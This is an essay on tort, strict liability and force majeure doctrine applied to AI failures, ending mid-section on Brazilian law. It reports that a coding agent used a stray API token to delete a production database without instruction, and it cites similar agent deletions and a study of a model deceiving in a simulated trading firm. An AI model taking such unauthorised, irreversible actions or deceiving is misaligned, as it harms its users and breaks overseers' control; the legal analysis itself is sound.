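# Treating AI failures as natural hazards or as defective products

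## Why the classification of an AI failure matters

An AI system sometimes does something its developer neither intended nor expected, and someone loses money, property or health as a result. Lawyers can treat the failure as a natural hazard, a misfortune that nobody is responsible for, as a freak flood may be. The loss then stays with whoever suffered it. They can also treat it as the result of how a company designed, made, tested or described a defective product, in which case the company may have to pay. Both approaches are much older than AI, and which of them fits AI is unsettled. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

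### The PocketOS deletion

Car-rental businesses use software from PocketOS, a small company, for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses depended on. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. This one was Cursor, a commercial product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

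The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the nine-second sequence a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token (a string that serves as a password between programs) and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company hosting the data, which deleted the storage volume that held the production data.

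Crane and Railway disagree about a good deal, but Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". On Saturday morning, people turned up to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories and emails. The incident caused a bad weekend and a lot of emergency work, but Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting damage was smaller than the first reports implied.

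One view is that PocketOS and the rental businesses should bear the weekend's losses themselves, as they would after a lightning strike, because none of the people involved wanted the software to do what it did.

Another answer is that whoever was careless is responsible, but in this case several parties could be called careless. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately and irreversibly, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. (Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.) Crane had created the token to manage domain names and says that nothing on the screen warned that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the broadest one was the easiest to create. Cursor, by Crane's account, advertised guardrails against destructive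 commands. Anthropic trained the model. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model for later, while many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It is entirely this guy's fault"). *Agentic AI contracts*, a note on the case by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, describes the division of responsibility between model provider, application developer and customer as an "emerging challenge", which the parties can partly settle in their contracts.

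The remaining answer is that the producer pays, no matter how careful it was. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) sets out four reasons for such a rule, given by the American legal scholar David Vladeck. First, it is unfair to leave innocent victims with the loss. Second, the producer can spread the cost through its prices. Third, nobody has to pay for expensive litigation over a fault that may be impossible to find. Fourth, a predictable rule is better for innovation. Even under such a rule, somebody would have to decide whether the producer of the PocketOS agent was Cursor, Anthropic or both.

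### The legal terms

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible for it, even if the two never had dealings. Contract law enforces the promises parties make to each other, including promises about who bears a loss. PocketOS was a paying customer of its vendors, so it could rely on its contracts with them. A traveller left without a car that Saturday had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic and would have to sue them in tort.

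Most tort claims over accidents are for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but a claimant suing over a product must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

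Courts ordinarily test causation by asking whether the damage would probably have happened anyway if the defendant had taken proper care. More than one lapse can meet this "but for" test. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token had had narrower permissions, if Railway had delayed deletions, or if the model had stopped to ask first. A court doesn't have to hold only one party responsible. Canadian legislation, for example, allows judges to divide liability among defendants according to their share of the fault.

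Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. According to the British Columbia Law Institute's review of the case law, Canadian courts set the threshold between possibility and probability. Possibility alone cannot be the standard, because everything that has happened was possible. The risk must be "real", meaning that a sensible person would not dismiss it as far-fetched.

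Limits on recovery for financial loss could also defeat PocketOS's claim under either framing. Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that negligence law sometimes restricts recovery for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property, and that American product liability law does so consistently. No one at PocketOS was hurt and nothing was physically damaged, so much of the company's loss would count as purely economic unless a court treated the deleted data as damaged property.

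### How training produces behavior that nobody wrote

In conventional software, a programmer writes down what the machine should do in each case. Herbosch compares such software to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. When the program goes wrong, an engineer can in principle find and correct the line responsible.

Developers make a machine-learning model differently, by training a large network of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. At first the weights produce nonsense. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. A spam filter trained on sorted emails learns rules for sorting new ones, so no programmer has to write them. The basic training task for a language model is predicting the next word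 of a text. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards or penalizes each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

People make consequential choices when training a model, about which data to use, what to reward and when to stop, but no one writes an instruction like "if the credentials do not match, delete the volume". The behavior comes out of the training process, and the developer discovers it by running the model and watching.

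Inspection and testing cannot reveal every way an AI system might fail. Even the people who produced a model cannot read its weights as instructions. Deep Patient, a system trained on the hospital records of 704,587 patients, predicted certain diseases very accurately, but its designers could not explain why. Nor can anyone test every input in advance, since that would mean reproducing every situation the system will ever meet. Models may also lack background knowledge that people take for granted. A person told to fix a login problem knows without being told that many things must not happen along the way. A model optimized for completing tasks may lack some of those constraints, and its developer may learn which ones only when something breaks. The British Columbia Law Institute considers it infeasible, now and perhaps forever, to write all such knowledge into a system.

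A model can be hard to predict without being random. The maker of a spam filter can measure how often it misfiles invoices, but cannot predict whether it will misfile a particular invoice tomorrow. How far such measurements extend to rare and serious failures is a contested empirical question.

### Emergent behavior, bugs, misuse and attacks

The American scholar Ryan Calo used "emergence" to describe unpredictably useful behavior by robots and software. For example, a helium balloon steered by a Google navigation system kept veering off course on a flight from Puerto Rico to Peru. The researchers thought something was wrong until they saw that the system had learned to tack against the wind like a sailing boat. Calo noted that emergence can also do harm, and the British Columbia Law Institute uses the word for unpredicted, original behavior, whether useful or harmful.

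Defining "emergent" as "unpredicted" creates a problem in legal disputes. Anyone who calls a failure emergent then concedes that nobody predicted it, which is usually what the parties are arguing about. A safer definition is behavior of a trained model that no one programmed or specifically intended, and that appears in training, testing or use. Whether anyone predicted the behavior, or should have, is then a separate question.

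An ordinary bug is a mistake in instructions that a person wrote. Australia's "Robodebt" system wrongly demanded money from about 433,000 people between 2016 and 2019. It seems to have followed its programmers' instructions to average people's incomes, a method with no legal basis, but outsiders could have mistaken it for an AI out of control. In a case of misuse, the user intends the harm, as when someone orders an agent to wipe a rival's files. In an attack, an outsider manipulates the system, for instance by altering a few pixels in an image so that the system no longer recognizes it.

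Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the people who talked to it and was producing racist and pro-Nazi messages within a day. Both the users and a design that let strangers teach the product in public contributed to this. Herbosch mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again, because its reward depends on collecting dust, and classifies this as a bug caused by developer oversight. The behavior is also emergent by the definition above, because nobody wrote an instruction to eject dust, but it resulted from a person's poor choice of reward. Calling a behavior emergent therefore doesn't show whether someone was careless.

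In the PocketOS deletion, Railway's interface worked as programmed, but the agent's step from a credential mismatch to deleting a volume was emergent. There was no attacker, and no user wanted the result. The agent produced an explanation listing the rules it had broken, which Crane treated as a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates such an account after the event, in answer to a question, in the same way as any other text.

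### Three kinds of ignorance

"No one could have known" is the natural defence after an emergent failure, and it can mean quite different things.

Calling an AI failure unpredictable may mean that no one knew which output would occur. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The developer's cars had completed that route safely 50,000 times. The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown stationary object, and by the time it registered a moving bicycle it was too late to avoid her. No engineer could have predicted the night or the sequence of errors, but everyone knew that a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian.

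Calling an AI failure unforeseeable may mean that no one knew this type of failure was possible. In 2018 the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee imagined a share-trading system that teaches itself to manipulate the market through its social media account. A few years later, researchers put a large language model in a simulated trading firm, told it to make profitable trades, and saw it deceive strategically, though nobody had asked or trained it to. The British Columbia Law Institute compares the two and remarks that the experiment makes Bathaee's hypothetical look realistic. Once someone has published such a failure, later developers can hardly claim that it was unimaginable.

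A failure may also be unforeseen only because no one looked for it. In one story, possibly apocryphal, a military network trained to tell friendly tanks from hostile ones did well in testing and badly in the field. The photographs of friendly tanks had been taken on sunny days and those of hostile tanks on overcast ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Testing it on a few pictures taken in different weather would have exposed the problem. Under the legal doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court can treat a party as knowing whatever reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The doctrine also applies to customers. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane calls that line "buried".

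For the vendors of coding agents, the PocketOS deletion looks like ignorance of the output. By April 2026, none of them could plausibly say that unrequested deletion was unheard of. In July 2025, a Replit agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on code changes (Fortune, 2025). Crane lists several earlier incidents involving Cursor itself. Such deletions continued afterwards. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

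A vendor could still describe the event more narrowly. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted to Crane prohibited destructive "git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code), and what the agent sent to Railway was not a git command. Perhaps the rule's writers foresaw deletions but not an agent that would find a stray token and use it to erase a volume at another company. Herbosch thinks this kind of argument fails for present systems, because negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and wrong outputs with obvious consequences are a foreseeable category. The British Columbia Law Institute is less confident, because it doubts that courts can easily tell a real risk from a far-fetched one when the behavior lies outside common human experience.

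Customers pay for an AI agent because it can deal with situations that nobody scripted, and it would be worth less if its developer could list in advance everything it would do. Calo called systems with this kind of autonomy "unpredictable by design". The British Columbia Law Institute objects that nobody puts the unpredictability in deliberately, though it grants that designers pursue autonomy at the risk of more unpredictability, and that some of it comes with high performance. When a database disappears, someone has to bear the loss, which raises the question of whether unpredictability excuses the developer or is part of what the developer sold.

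## The act-of-God defence and its requirement of a natural cause

The leading British cases on acts of God are mostly about floods, usually ones involving something a person had built, such as a lake or a culvert. Judges had to decide how much of the damage to attribute to nature and how much to the builder. A similar question arises when a model does something that the people who trained it did not want.

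The usual definition of an act of God is an event "due to natural causes directly and exclusively, without human intervention", which no reasonable amount of foresight and care could have prevented. Lord Justice James gave this definition in *Nugent v Smith* (1876), a case about a mare injured while in a carrier's care. The High Court of Australia's *The Commissioner of Railways (Western Australia) v Stewart and Others* (1936) quotes it as the one most lawyers accept.

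Under that definition, the defendant must prove that the cause was natural, that no human act contributed to it, that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the event, and that reasonable care could not have prevented the harm. Gaps in the evidence therefore count against the defendant.

### Floods and the things people build

In 1856 the Earl of Glasgow replaced a thorn hedge with a solid stone wall. Two years later floodwater collected behind the wall, broke through it and damaged the land of Hugh Tennent, who sued. Tennent argued that the hedge had let surplus water through and that the wall should have had openings. The House of Lords decided against him in 1864. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Hugh Tennent v. The Earl of Glasgow*, a stream a third of a mile away had burst its banks after unprecedented rain, and there was no evidence that water had ever come that way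 before. The Lords called this *damnum fatale*, the Scottish equivalent of an act of God. They also accepted that the wall had neither caused nor aggravated the build-up. The result depends on that finding, which looks generous to the Earl because the water collected behind his wall.

*Nichols v Marsland* (1876) tested the second requirement, the absence of any human contribution. The defendant owned a chain of artificial ornamental lakes that had existed for many years without doing damage. On 18 June 1872, after extraordinary rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off the county's bridges downstream. The county's lawyers pointed out, correctly as a matter of physics, that the weight of the water already in the lakes, which a person had put there, must have helped to break the dams. The court replied that in law the floodwater was the sole proximate cause, meaning the only cause close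 enough to the damage to count, and compared it to "the last drop which makes the cup overflow".

A human contribution does not always defeat the defence, despite the word "exclusively" in James's definition. Marsland had built something harmless in itself, and an outside force overwhelmed it. The jury had also found that she was not negligent and could not reasonably have anticipated so large a flood. The court insisted that an act of God is not the same as an absence of negligence, so a defendant who has taken every care must still show an act of nature.

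The defence failed, however, in *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917) and its companion appeal, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*. To make a park in the valley of a stream, the town had put the stream into a culvert and raised the ground, which left the neighbouring road as the lowest point. When exceptionally heavy rain fell for more than an hour, the culvert could not take the water. The flood ran down the road, carried away a garage and brought down railway walls. The Lord Chancellor held that anyone who replaces a natural channel must make the replacement able to carry the water brought down "even by extraordinary rainfall". The town had to pay because it had changed where the water went, even though the rain was natural.

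The Australian railway case shows that a record-breaking storm is not necessarily an act of God. On 8 March 1934 a storm dropped 5.78 inches of rain on the town of York in 24 hours, twice the town's previous record. The water backed up behind a railway embankment built in 1885 and then burst through it, flooding properties on both sides. Chief Justice Latham accepted that this was the most violent storm York had ever experienced, but he rejected the defence because tropical storms of that kind occur from time to time in many parts of Australia, and a prudent engineer would have allowed for one.

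Latham also considered a fallback defence to negligence. The railway might not need to prove an act of God if it could show that a reasonable person would not have provided against the storm, but it failed to show this too. The act-of-God defence therefore matters most where liability is strict, so proof of care is not enough.

### Buffalo Creek

On the morning of 26 February 1972, a mine-waste dam in Logan County, West Virginia, collapsed and sent 132 million gallons of water and sludge down the Buffalo Creek valley. At least 118 people died, seven more were missing, and about 4,000 lost their homes. A subsidiary of the Pittston Company owned the dam. According to MSHA, the federal mine-safety agency, Pittston officials blamed 3.7 inches of rain over three days and called the disaster "an act of God".

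State investigators disagreed. *The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (1973), the report of the Governor's Ad Hoc Commission of Inquiry, concluded, "No evidence of an act of God was found". Mining companies had dumped waste across the valley until it worked as a dam, whether or not they had meant to build one. It stood on 40 to 100 feet of weak sludge. Nobody had prepared a foundation or compacted the material beyond an occasional pass with a bulldozer, and the single overflow pipe was too small and too high. The vice-president in charge testified that he was not technically qualified to build safe dams, and he had not asked for help from anyone who was.

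As an example of competent practice, the commission also heard that U.S. Steel had built two larger waste dams near Gary, in the same state. Each had a drain that could carry all the runoff from a four-inch rainfall, more than the 3.7 inches Pittston blamed for the collapse. *The Buffalo Creek mineral waste facility failure, 1972* (Stava 1985) reports that experts later described the rain as typical of late winter in the area. Pittston officials were worried enough to measure the water every two hours during the night before the collapse, yet they told none of the residents and sent away two deputy sheriffs who had come to help with a possible evacuation.

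Pittston could meet the first requirement, because the rain was a natural cause, but it failed the other three. The commission was not a court, and the survivors and families settled out of court, as West Virginia Public Broadcasting notes, so their case produced no ruling on the defence. The commission, which had heard 91 witnesses, also criticized state and federal agencies and said the laws on dams were so loosely written that nobody could tell which agency was in charge.

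### How better forecasting narrows the defence

In *Nichols*, the court said that the owner of the lakes might have lost if the flood had been no greater than floods that "had happened before and might be expected to occur again". Each recorded flood therefore makes it harder to call the next one of that size an act of God. In an earlier English case, *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), the court similarly judged a water company's precautions against frost by what a prudent person would have learned from experience of ordinary years. Latham went further and counted experience from other parts of the country.

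Forecasts narrow the defence further, because they allow people to prevent more harm by taking care. The *Nichols* jury found that the owner might have prevented the damage if she had anticipated the flood. Her defence depended on her not knowing that the flood was coming, and a modern weather warning could have defeated it by giving her time to lower the lakes. The defence can still apply to events that people foresee but cannot stop, although even then they can often move whatever is in the way.

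A defendant cannot preserve the act-of-God defence by choosing not to monitor for danger. Pittston had installed no instruments to measure water pressure or ground movement inside the dam. The Buffalo Creek commission observed that such instruments were readily available and that their readings would have shown that collapse was imminent.

### Three AI failures

Suppose a company uses a monitoring program to block dangerous commands from its AI agent. A flood knocks out the data centre that runs the monitor. The agent runs elsewhere, so it keeps working and deletes a customer's records.

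The flood was natural, and if it was bad enough, nobody could reasonably have anticipated it. But it only removed a safeguard, and a system that people had built and left running deleted the records. That makes this case weaker on the second requirement than *Nichols*, where the floodwater itself broke the dams. It probably fails the fourth requirement as well, because the company could have programmed the agent to stop whenever the monitor went silent. The defence fits better if the customer's only complaint is that the monitoring service was down for a day. That dispute would normally depend on the contract, especially any force majeure clause, in which the parties agree in advance which outside events excuse a failure to perform.

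A developer would have a stronger defence if cosmic radiation caused the failure. A particle from space can strike a memory chip and change a stored 0 into a 1, which could alter a model's behaviour if the number is part of its weights. The cause is as natural as lightning, and no one contributed to it. But such errors can be anticipated. Engineers have known about them for decades, and many servers use error-correcting memory, which stores extra check digits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. A developer that skipped this protection on a system where errors could hurt people would fail the third and fourth requirements. One that used it, and suffered a rare error it could not repair, would have a respectable argument. It would still have to prove that the flip happened and caused the bad output. That would be difficult, since a computer constantly overwrites its memory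 and a model can produce bad outputs without a memory error.

A model can work exactly as its training left it and still do something nobody expected, like the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. No flood or particle caused that failure. People chose the training data and rewards and gave the agent access to a live system, so the failure misses the first two requirements, however surprising it was. The developer might satisfy the third if nobody could have anticipated that type of harm, and perhaps the fourth if no reasonable test or safeguard would have helped, but it needs all four. Even proof that the developer took perfect care would show only that it was not negligent, which *Nichols* treats as different from showing an act of God.

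No AI developer appears to have pleaded act of God over a model's behavior, perhaps because the defence requires a natural cause. Such a plea could easily have gone unnoticed in an obscure court filing.

### The argument that models are grown

Someone who wanted to extend the act-of-God defence to trained models would have decent support, much of it from developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credited to his co-founder Chris Olah, and compared the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. In remarks dated 25 May 2026, which a Vatican website published, Olah (2026) said that we understand an airplane because we designed every part of it, but that AI models "are not like that" and are instead "grown".

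According to this argument, if that is right, no human authored the harmful behavior. When a bridge collapses, an expert can check the designer's drawings for the error, but a language model has no such drawings. The process that produced the model looks more like biology, which is part of nature, than like engineering.

The defence has also been applied to damage caused partly by an animal. In *Carstairs v Taylor* (1871), a rat gnawed through a gutter box on a warehouse roof, and heavy rain came in and wet a tenant's rice on the ground floor. The court treated the rain and the rat together as an act of God. If an animal's unplanned behavior can count as a natural cause, the defence is not limited to weather, and a developer could ask why a grown model should be treated differently.

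But the rat came from outside, as the floodwater did in *Nichols*, and did not belong to the landlord. A court would have less sympathy for a landlord who bred rats in the roof and sold them.

The developers' own descriptions also weaken the argument. In the same passage, Amodei says that developers "set the high-level conditions that direct and shape growth", which is human intervention. Developers lack detailed control over the result and an understanding of how it works, but the act-of-God defence has never excused people on that ground alone. It did not excuse the town of Greenock, which had not designed the path of the flood down its road.

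The judges in *Nugent v Smith* distinguished act of God from inherent vice. Inherent vice excuses a carrier from paying when the thing it carries comes to harm through "some quality inherent in its nature", as when a mare panics and hurts herself. That excuse protects someone transporting another person's animal, whereas a developer whose model misbehaves because of its own tendencies is closer to the person who raised the mare and sold her as suitable for children.

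### Keeping dangerous things

Even if a court accepted that a model is a natural thing, the developer might be worse off, because the law is often stricter with people who keep dangerous natural things than with people who build machines.

The classic authority is the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built on land above old coal workings. According to Open Casebook's *Fletcher v. Rylands*, the defendants did not know the workings were there. Water broke through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The Lords approved the rule that anyone who gathers on their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" bears the risk of its escape. Although the water was natural, the mill owner was liable because he had collected it for his own purposes, and it did not matter that nobody had designed the route it took.

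The same judgment left act of God as a possible excuse, and the defendant in *Nichols* escaped liability on that ground. The excuse covers an outside event that releases the thing, such as an extraordinary flood that breaks a dam, but not the thing behaving according to its nature. For AI, an earthquake that destroyed a containment system might qualify, but a tendency the model picked up in training would not.

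Rules about wild animals work in a similar way. A tiger's keeper is liable for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful and the tiger had always been gentle. The rule is strict partly because wild animals are unpredictable, so the keeper cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the United Kingdom's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents, treating the person who releases an agent like an animal's keeper. Users would face strict liability for agents of a known "dangerous species", such as those without safeguards.

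The paper acknowledges a problem with its proposal. An agent may never have behaved dangerously before, so its user would have had no way of knowing that it could. Whether this matters depends on how the law classifies the agent. Under the Animals Act, the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even if the individual animal gave no warning, while the keeper of an ordinary dog is generally liable only for dangerous characteristics the keeper knew about. A court or legislature would have to decide whether to treat an AI agent like a dangerous species or like a dog, and most agents now on sale seem closer to dogs. A developer that has seen its models misbehave in testing also knows much more than a customer does about how that kind of agent behaves.

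### Limits of the strict rules

These analogies answer the claim that growth is an excuse, but they do not establish that AI developers are strictly liable. English courts have spent more than a century narrowing the rule in *Rylands*. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone maliciously blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the water damaged stock on the floor below. The Privy Council held that the occupier was not liable, because the rule requires a special use of land that increases the danger to others, and ordinary plumbing is not such a use. Developers will find it easier to make the same argument as AI agents become more ordinary.

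The House of Lords' *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993) restored foreseeability as a condition of liability under *Rylands*. A tannery had spilled solvent that eventually contaminated a water supply, but it was not liable because nobody at the time could have foreseen that type of damage. A developer sued under *Rylands* could therefore argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003) refused to apply the rule to a burst water pipe that caused an embankment carrying a gas main to slip. The rule also concerns things that escape from one person's land to another's, which does not easily describe software sending a command over the internet.

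American courts turned the idea behind *Rylands* into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. These activities are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. The legal scholars Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil have argued for applying strict liability to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it. In one of its examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general strict-liability rule would make the developer pay merely for having released a model that teaches well.

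The wider economic objection in that article is that developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring to society. If they had to bear all of the costs, they might withhold useful abilities such as medical diagnosis. Weil replies that governments could subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that under a general subsidy, developers would still have the same reason to make a model refuse any request that might end in a lawsuit.

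This objection is strong for misuse and for reasonable answers that turned out to be wrong, but weaker for unexpected misbehavior by the model itself. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that a family should recover damages without proof of fault if a model actively encourages a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan also prefers ordinary negligence law to strict liability, and so does not want to treat AI failures as natural hazards either.

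English law can still leave the loss from an AI failure with the victim, as the natural-hazard framing would. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce's position is that a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless someone was at fault, apart from a narrow area of product liability. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, another account of the statement, that developers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. That exception does not require a natural cause, and Abungu (2026) expects developers to use it by arguing that they took reasonable care and could not have imagined the outcome.

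## Force majeure in AI contracts and statutes

Force majeure excuses a party that has failed to do what it promised. It can cover wars, strikes and government orders as well as floods, so a developer may still try to claim it without pointing to a natural cause. In common-law countries it applies only as the contract provides, so it is not a defense against a stranger who sues in tort. Civil codes, such as those of France and Brazil, include a general rule that applies even if the parties never discussed force majeure.

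### Clauses in common-law countries

*Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a party invoking a force majeure clause must prove that the event falls within the clause and caused the failure to perform. If the contract has no such clause, the party must rely on other doctrines, such as impossibility.

New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987), the tenants of a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance their lease required, because insurers had stopped selling it to businesses like theirs. The lease excused failures caused by riots, bad weather, labour disputes and "other similar causes", but New York's highest court held that this wording did not cover the inability to get insurance. A clause must specifically include the event, and general words at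 the end of a list cover only things of the same kind. According to Quinn Emanuel, Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad wording between sophisticated businesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law for most customers outside Europe, and California is a partial exception to the common-law rule. Section 1511 of its Civil Code excuses performance prevented by the operation of law or by an "irresistible, superhuman cause", even if the contract has no force majeure clause. "Superhuman" here means roughly the same as "act of God", so that ground would not help a developer whose model misbehaved.

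### Article 1218 of the French Civil Code

The French Civil Code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), ruled out damages when force majeure or a *cas fortuit* (a chance event) had prevented performance. The modern version is Article 1218, which Baker McKenzie's *Force Majeure Comparative Table* divides into four elements. The event must be beyond the control of the debtor (the party who owes performance), and it must prevent performance. The debtor also could not reasonably have anticipated the event when the contract was made, and appropriate measures could not have avoided its effects. The parties can change this definition or exclude the rule.

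Suppose an accounting firm in Lyon promises to file a client's tax return by a deadline and gives the job to an AI agent. The night before the deadline, the agent deletes the client's records.

The firm would struggle to show that this was beyond its control, since it chose the agent and gave it access to the records. Džipković (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Contractual Performance*, goes further and argues that a deficient AI system can never be force majeure. Force majeure is usually defined as an event external to the debtor, and AI, however autonomous, is a tool the debtor uses.

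"Never" is probably too strong for French law. Article 1218 requires an event beyond the debtor's control but does not mention externality. In 2006 France's highest civil court excused a supplier who could not deliver a custom-built machine because he had fallen seriously ill, even though an illness is internal to the debtor. But the accountants chose to use an agent, unlike someone who falls ill, so the control test will usually lead to Džipković's result.

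Foreseeability depends on the date of the contract. An accounting firm that signed in 2019 could perhaps argue that nobody expected software to delete files without being told to, but a firm that signed after the Replit and PocketOS deletions could not. Either firm would also have to explain why it kept no separate copy of the records, which would have been an appropriate measure.

The last element, that the event prevented performance, is easy to overlook. If the firm has the paper originals and enough staff to prepare the return by hand overnight, the agent's failure has made the job unpleasant and expensive but has not prevented it.

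When force majeure applies, a temporary obstacle normally suspends the obligation, though a long enough delay can justify ending the contract. A permanent obstacle ends the contract automatically. French Business Law's *Article 1351 of the French Civil Code* adds that permanent impossibility does not release a debtor who agreed to bear the risk. The firm could therefore lose this defense by promising its client that the agent would work.

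A firm whose force majeure defence fails may still not owe damages. In some French contracts the firm promises only diligent effort, and the client then has to prove that the firm was careless. German law, as Džipković describes it, presumes fault, but a debtor can rebut this by proving reasonable care. A debtor who used an autonomous system properly might avoid liability this way, leaving the client with the loss even though no outside event occurred.

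### The providers' clauses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover force majeure in one sentence, which excuses either party for failing to perform, or for performing late, to the extent that the cause was "circumstances beyond its reasonable control", and gives no examples. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* mentions governmental action, terrorism, earthquakes "or other acts of God", labor conditions and power failures, and does not excuse non-payment.

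OpenAI has since replaced that agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. The new agreement still excuses failures caused by conditions beyond either party's reasonable control, according to *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Google Cloud's clause, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Neither party liable for Force Majeure events*, uses almost the same words as Anthropic's and then lists acts of God, natural disasters, terrorism, riots and war.

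A provider could argue that its own model's misbehavior was beyond its reasonable control because nobody wrote the behavior and neither inspection nor testing could be sure of finding it. Anthropic's clause suits this argument best because it doesn't list specific events. Google's does, so a court applying New York's approach would ask whether a misbehaving model resembles a listed event such as a riot or an earthquake.

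The argument is still weak, mainly because of the word "reasonable". A provider cannot dictate each output, but it decides how to train and test a model and when to release it, and it can withdraw a bad one. Most of the surprises that matter will be ones the provider could have made less likely or less harmful. The clauses also excuse failures and delays in performance, which more naturally describes an outage than an agent deleting a database while the service is running.

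Companies can write a force majeure clause to cover more kinds of failure. Teladoc, an online healthcare company, lists "mechanical, electronic, or communications failure" in its clause, according to ConductAtlas. An AI provider could likewise add "unexpected model behavior", though its customers' lawyers would probably notice the addition. No court appears to have decided whether ordinary force majeure wording already covers such behavior.

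### Why disclaimers and caps usually matter more

A provider needs an excuse only if it has broken a promise, and these contracts contain few promises about how a model will behave. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate or free of errors. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that the services will materially conform to their documentation but disclaims nearly everything else. Both companies make the customer responsible for checking whether outputs suit the intended use, and Anthropic also makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

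If a customer still has a valid claim, the liability cap limits how much it can recover. Anthropic excludes compensation for lost profits, revenue and data, and limits the rest to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that spends $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, however much damage the agent caused. The limits apply to negligence and strict product liability, even when the damage was foreseeable. The cap is easier to invoke than force majeure, because the provider mostly has to show what the customer paid, rather than prove what happened and why it could not reasonably have controlled it.

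OpenAI also caps its liability at 12 months' payments, but the May 2025 version of its terms makes an exception for gross negligence, meaning a serious departure from ordinary care, and for willful misconduct. Lander & Rogers warn that a cap based on price may be unrelated to a customer's potential losses when an agent can do catastrophic harm in seconds. They doubt that vendors will accept blanket liability for everything an agent does, but think some may accept liability for failing to monitor, test or keep backups. Providers can also restrict risky uses. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud's terms now bar customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities, a change it detected in October 2026.

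Courts do not always enforce these terms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) imagined a city whose AI traffic system changes signals erratically and causes serious accidents. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that excluded liability in its standard terms would have to show that the exclusion was reasonable, which is harder when the system itself created the danger. Džipković notes that French law does not let a business exclude liability for bodily injury or for breaking an essential obligation of the contract.

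Anthropic and OpenAI choose Irish law for business customers in the EU and the UK, so the English and French rules are more likely to matter further down the supply chain, for instance between the Lyon accountants and their client. A liability cap also binds only those who agreed to it, and the traveller who found no rental car waiting after the PocketOS deletion had no contract with Anthropic, although a purely financial loss would be difficult to recover for other reasons.

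### Events inside and outside the business

Brazil's Civil Code excuses a debtor for a fortuitous event whose effects were impossible to avoid, but courts distinguish internal fortuitous events (*fortuito interno*) from external ones (*fortuito externo*). A business remains liable for an internal event, even an unexpected one, because it belongs to the risks of the business. An external event is unrelated to those risks and can excuse the business.

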